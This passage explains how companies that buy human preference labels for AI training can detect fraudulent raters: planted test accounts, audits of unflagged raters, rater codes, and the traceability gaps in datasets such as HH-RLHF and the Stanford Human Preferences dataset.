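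A supplier that keeps the wages of everyone it flags saves money with each false accusation. If each of the 194 honest raters were owed $200, the supplier would save $38,800. It could remove this incentive by holding disputed pay in a separate account until someone has reviewed the case. It also should not bill its client for labels it has refused to pay for.

### Testing the check itself

A company can estimate how much fraud its checks catch by planting fake raters. It could pay testers to run 50 accounts, with some clicking at random, some copying a chatbot's answers and others controlled by one person. The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are tests, and the company must keep those accounts' labels out of its training data. If the check catches 45 of the 50, the best estimate of its detection rate is 90%, but with so few accounts the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.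 The estimate applies only to the kinds of fraud the testers tried.

The company should also plant honest accounts, such as those of two housemates who share an internet connection or an employee who travels. These would show which innocent habits trigger the check, but measuring the overall rate of false alarms would require a large random sample of ordinary raters.

Audits of unflagged raters can find tricks that nobody planned for. In the opening example, 30 of the 9,536 unflagged raters are fraudulent. A thorough audit of a random 500 would find one or two of them on average, with about a 21% chance of finding none. If it found none, the company could be about 95% confident that it had missed no more than 57 fraudulent raters, so if it had confirmed 270 others, its detection rate would be at least 83%.

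Successful appeals also reveal mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. Honest raters may give up if they aren't told why they were flagged, and someone who runs 40 accounts is practiced at writing appeals.

The company can clean the data only if it knows which labels came from which rater. Each label should carry a random code for its rater, and the supplier should store the names separately and delete them when it no longer needs them. If the company discovers a fake rater six months later, it can remove that rater's labels before the next training run and test how much they changed the model.

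Some public preference datasets lack these codes. Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs chosen and rejected conversations but includes nothing to link two labels by the same person. PRISM identifies its raters by code, which let Ghafouri and colleagues find people who contradicted themselves.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses Reddit votes in place of raters' judgments. It contains 385,000 comparisons between comments, each labeled with the comment that people seemed to prefer based on the votes. Someone who bought upvotes for one of those comments could have created a false preference label without knowing it. The dataset identifies the comments but not the voters, so only Reddit could check whose accounts cast the votes.
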